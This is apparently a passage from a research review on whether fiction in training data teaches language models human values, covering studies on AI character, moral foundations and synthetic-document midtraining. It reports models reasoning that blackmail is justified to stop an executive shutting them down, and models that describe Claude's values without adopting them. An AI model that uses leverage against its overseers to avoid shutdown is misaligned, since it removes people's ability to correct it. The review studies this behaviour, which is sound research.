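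Removing such films from the training data may therefore improve the model's idea of an AI but also take away some of its evidence about human fears. The same applies to Finn's killer robots, which many people have told stories about because people care about staying alive and in control.

A model can also misbehave despite having accurate knowledge of human norms. Kutasov and colleagues print some of the reasoning that models typically gave before they blackmailed Kyle. In one passage, the model writes that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then concludes that its goal is too important to let Kyle shut it down. The stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail, but they didn't need to teach the model that blackmail is wrong.

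Further evidence suggests that a model can know a character's values without acting on them. After training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. The difference remained even in the finished version of Claude Opus 4.5. Soares warned that a system could understand human values without being motivated by them, and these models seem to have learned a description of Claude more thoroughly than they adopted it.

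Tice and colleagues asked models what an AI assistant would do in each scenario. They could also have asked the same models which of the two actions most people would approve of. If the model trained on ordinary text had answered that question well while still choosing the misaligned action 45% of the time, the problem would have been its idea of how an AI behaves, not its knowledge of people.

One of their results is weak evidence of such knowledge. The model trained on almost no text about AI chose the acceptable action 69% of the time on the first set of questions and 78% on the held-out set. It had few examples of AIs to imitate, so it may have relied on what texts in general imply about lying, stealing and disobeying. But it could also have responded to the wording of the options. Even if it did use general moral knowledge, it could have learned that from advice columns and court reports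 as easily as from novels.

### Whether models learn human values from stories

Models learn something about morality from text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research that uses moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's proposal that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity. Researchers can detect from a model's internal activity which of these concerns a text involves, though nobody trained the model to use these categories. According to the review, training mostly on English text can also bias models towards the values of rich Western societies. These findings are about training text as a whole, and a model could have formed the same concepts without any novels in its training data.

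A model can have people's moral concepts without giving them the same weight. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave questions from a survey based on Haidt's theory to models from most of the major developers and compared their answers with those of a nationally representative sample of people. The models differed from the people and from one another, and these differences were larger for more capable models. An earlier study cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found instead that larger models were closer to human moral and political values. The two studies tested different models, and both results are hard to interpret because post-training changes how a model answers such questions. If an assistant gives purity less weight than most people do, the cause may be its developer's post-training and not the text it learned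 from earlier.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, come closer to the question because they added a particular value, compassion for animals, to a model and measured the result. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports. The documents described organisations that took animal welfare into account and got better results. They also claimed that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures, but never told the reader to care about animals. On 26 questions about the treatment of animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message.

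The model trained on documents also showed more compassion for humans, whom the documents did not discuss. But its advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison between the two formats is also uneven, because the document-trained model learned from about 27 times as much text about compassion as the other model. The same Google model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher grades to answers that echoed its own phrases.

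Even if the result holds up, it concerns a value the researchers chose. The documents made claims about what AI systems are like, so they may have taught the model a character, as Anthropic's stories did. To learn human values, a model would have to use people's own stories to discover something about those people that nobody had set out to teach it.

Experiments that put a story in the prompt can show whether it sways a model for the length of a conversation, but not what the model learned from the novels in its training data. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026), for example, examines whether models make worse moral decisions when they have just read a negative story. Such an effect would resemble the way "Murder at the Mall" persuaded human readers.

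None of these experiments varies the amount of human fiction in a model's training and tests how accurately the model predicts people's values. Researchers could adapt Roland and So's design to do this by training one model on non-fiction alone and another on the same total amount of text, with novels replacing some of the non-fiction. They would then have both models predict how people in a particular country and decade answered a survey about their values, and compare the predictions with the real answers. The training data would have to exclude the survey results and any articles about them.

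The researchers would also need a third model, trained on letters, diaries or interviews instead of novels. If the novels helped no more than these texts did, the benefit would come from reading about people's lives, and the fictional element would add nothing. Examining the survey results by subject would also help, since novels deal with marriage far more than with pensions and might improve the model's predictions only about marriage.
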